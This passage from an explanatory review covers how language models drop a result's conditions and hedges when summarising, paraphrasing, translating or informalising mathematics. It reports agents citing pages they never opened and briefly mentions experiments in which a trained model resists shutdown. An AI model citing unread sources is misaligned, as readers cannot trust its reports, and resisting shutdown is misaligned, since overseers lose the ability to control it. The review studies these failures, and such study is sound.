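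On ResearcherBench, one of the four sets of questions, 27% of conclusions by GPT-5.6 Sol scored at least 3, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Every system's rate was at least 22% on every set. The true rates may be lower, since a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's verdicts of 3 or more.

One reason summaries leave out a result's conditions is that agents often cite pages without opening them. GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on search results, often short snippets. An agent can't pass on a condition it never read, even if it could have read the whole paper.

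### Passing a text from model to model

Models increasingly summarise text that other models wrote. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) sent a 195-word news story about library renovations through chains of 100 calls to Gemini 3.0 Flash. Each call received the previous message and a request to share the important parts with the next AI agent. The story contained 26 details they could track.

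On average, about nine details survived, and most of the losses came in the first 20 passes. The city's name survived in every chain. Hedges, such as a councilman's warning that the budget was "likely to increase", had a half-life of one pass, as did the claims people made about the project. Asking the last model to write for a human reader restored none of the lost details. The request for the important parts partly explains the losses, because it allows a model to drop the rest.

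In a second experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara started with ten texts about artificial sweeteners, which ranged from very hedged to absurdly confident. After 100 passes, all ten had drifted to a similar, moderate level of confidence. That level would suit a news story better than a theorem, whose conclusion is certain but holds only under its conditions. For example, "noughts and crosses usually ends in a draw" hedges a result that is certain and leaves out its condition, that both players play perfectly.

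Repeated translation can do more damage. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. In one original story, a lorry driver was fined because slabs fell from his vehicle and wrecked a passing car. In the version after ten rounds through Thai, a bus was fined. In the version after 100, a small car received compensation for hitting a rock, and there had been an explosion.

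Texts translated through French lost far less than those translated through Thai, possibly because the models were trained on more French. When each round went through both French and Thai and two models shared the work, only about 6% of the facts in the output matched the original after ten rounds. These models had seven to nine billion parameters, so the figures probably overstate how much a leading model would lose today.

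Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase their own output five times. For scientific findings, nearly all the change in certainty came in the first pass, but for radiology reports it kept growing. The share of radiology sentences that Claude Haiku 4.5 had made more certain rose from 20% to 40%.

### Settings and instructions

*Temperature* is a setting that controls how random a model's output is. At zero, the model picks its most probable next word each time. The studies disagree on whether a low temperature helps:

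| Change | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 instead of 0.7 | Peters and Chin-Yee | odds of a generalized conclusion fell by 76% |
| Temperature near 0 | Mohamed and colleagues | a slight loss of facts in two rounds, then stable |
| Temperature 0 instead of 1 | Belem and colleagues | changes in certainty became 9% to 20% more common |
| Instructions to keep the meaning and certainty and add nothing unsupported | Belem and colleagues | news rewrites with changed certainty fell from 64% to 42% |
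| Full documents plus instructions to match claims to evidence | Singha Roy and colleagues | material overstatement fell from 29% to 12% (Luna) and from 61% to 25% (Sonnet 5) |

The results on temperature don't strictly contradict each other, because the researchers measured different things in different models. At a lower temperature, a model may keep more facts and still replace "may" with "is". However, the results mean that a low temperature is not a general remedy.

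Supplying the source looks more promising. For Luna and Sonnet 5, the documents and instructions together achieved much more than either did alone. A model needs both the text that states the conditions and instructions that lead it to include them.

### Do models keep a theorem's hypotheses?

Nobody seems to have given models papers that prove theorems, asked for plain summaries and counted how many of the theorems' hypotheses the summaries keep. The medical figures can't substitute for that experiment, because two of Peters and Chin-Yee's three criteria would be useless for theorems. Mathematicians state theorems in the present tense anyway, and theorems rarely recommend anything. Only the third criterion, generic sentences, matters for theorems.

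The closest test, *Objects Without Morphisms* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026), concerns translation between branches of mathematics. It starts from the fact that a noun can imply a hypothesis without stating it. For example, "probability" implies that the total is 1. *Measure* is a more general notion of size that also covers length and area, and its total need not be 1. The chance that an event doesn't happen is 1 minus the chance that it does. Restated for measures, this becomes "the size of everything outside a set is 1 minus the size of the set", which is false unless the writer adds that the total size is 1.

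Wang and colleagues asked seven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to rewrite statements in new vocabulary. When the new vocabulary was more general, 60.6% of the rewrites covered more cases than the original, and none covered fewer. Only 21.6% stated the hypothesis that the original noun had implied. Every model made the mistake, though the most capable made it least often.

A wider statement can still be true, because some theorems also hold in the more general setting. The low rate doesn't show that models are worse than people. Wang and colleagues found the hypothesis in only 4.2% of human-written statements. However, those were existing statements rather than translations, and they used the narrower vocabulary, in which the noun already implies the hypothesis.

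Telling the models to state every hypothesis they needed raised the rate to 89.2%. They also began to state hypotheses that the vocabulary already implied, but a redundant condition does little harm in a summary for outsiders. This instruction worked better than a general request for accuracy, perhaps because it names what summaries tend to omit.

The same loss could easily occur in summaries of the AI theorems. The adjectives in "optimal policies" and "calibrated language models" are hypotheses of the theorems. If a summarizing model writes "AI systems" instead, it drops the hypothesis without deleting any clause that looks like a condition.

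Paraphrasing can also strengthen a theorem's conclusion. For example, if a number divides two others, it divides their sum. *FormInv* (2026), an audit of a mathematical test set, found a paraphrase in which a number divides a sum "exactly when" it divides both parts. This is false because 3 divides 2 + 4 but divides neither 2 nor 4. Claude, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek correctly judged the paraphrase false, so models can sometimes catch this kind of error when asked to look for it.

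### Matching prose to a formal statement

A computer-checked theorem is a better source for a summariser because its formal statement contains every hypothesis. *AIProver* (2026) argues that models therefore turn formal mathematics into prose much more reliably than the reverse, and that when they fail, they mostly omit something or shift the meaning in paraphrase. Its developers had Claude Opus 4.8 write the prose and a different model compare it with the formal version. Claude revised the texts that the other model rejected, and people reviewed those that never passed.

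Such a judge can catch errors, but it can't certify that the two versions agree. *Symbolic Informalization* (2026) explains that no automatic comparison is possible, because ordinary mathematical language has no formal definition.

Researchers have several partial checks. *FMC* (2025), a collection of competition problems in formal language, translates each formal statement back into prose and has a model compare it with the original. It warns that a formal version can contain every element of a problem and still confuse the conditions with the goal. *Does My Embedding Reflect That A = B?* (2026) has a model list a theorem's hypotheses and conclusions before rephrasing it, to reduce the chance that the rephrasing changes the theorem. Nearly the same checklist would suit human coders.

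*Natural Language Translation of Formal Proofs through Informalization of Proof Steps* (2025) comes closer to measuring summaries, but only on 17 proofs. The researchers listed the points each summary should mention, such as the proposition and the theorems used. The summaries captured 87 of 108 points fully and 11 partly. The score doesn't count missing hypotheses separately from other missing points. A summary could also mention every point and still claim too much.

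### "Formally proven"

Language models write all of Longterm Wiki, a reference site largely about AI and its risks. Its entry on power-seeking AI lists the theoretical foundation as "Formally proven" and describes the claim as "empirically validated".

"Formally proven" is a fair description of Turner and colleagues' theorem, but the entry is about AI systems, and the phrase leaves out the theorem's four conditions. The theorem applies to optimal policies in Markov decision processes with certain symmetries, and it holds for most reward functions, not all.

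"Empirically validated" can't refer to the theorem either, because a theorem doesn't need experiments to confirm it. An experiment in which a trained model resists shutdown is evidence about that model in that test, and no such model is an optimal policy in Turner's sense. The proof and the experiments concern different claims, but the two ratings together suggest that a single claim has both a proof and data behind it.

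The site's production process makes such a rating easy to publish. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does most of the writing, and another Claude model automatically summarizes the pages and grades them for quality and importance. The site's creator has warned that a grade or percentage without a citation may be only Claude's guess, but a reader who arrives from a search engine may never see that warning. The site does keep a public history of which sessions edited each page.

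A model may not have invented the overstatement, since people had already made similar ones about the same theorem. The entry is also a single example, so it can't show how often machine-written pages contain errors. Still, a more accurate rating could have been as short as "Proved for optimal policies in some symmetric environments", which would at least prompt readers to ask whether a chatbot is an optimal policy.
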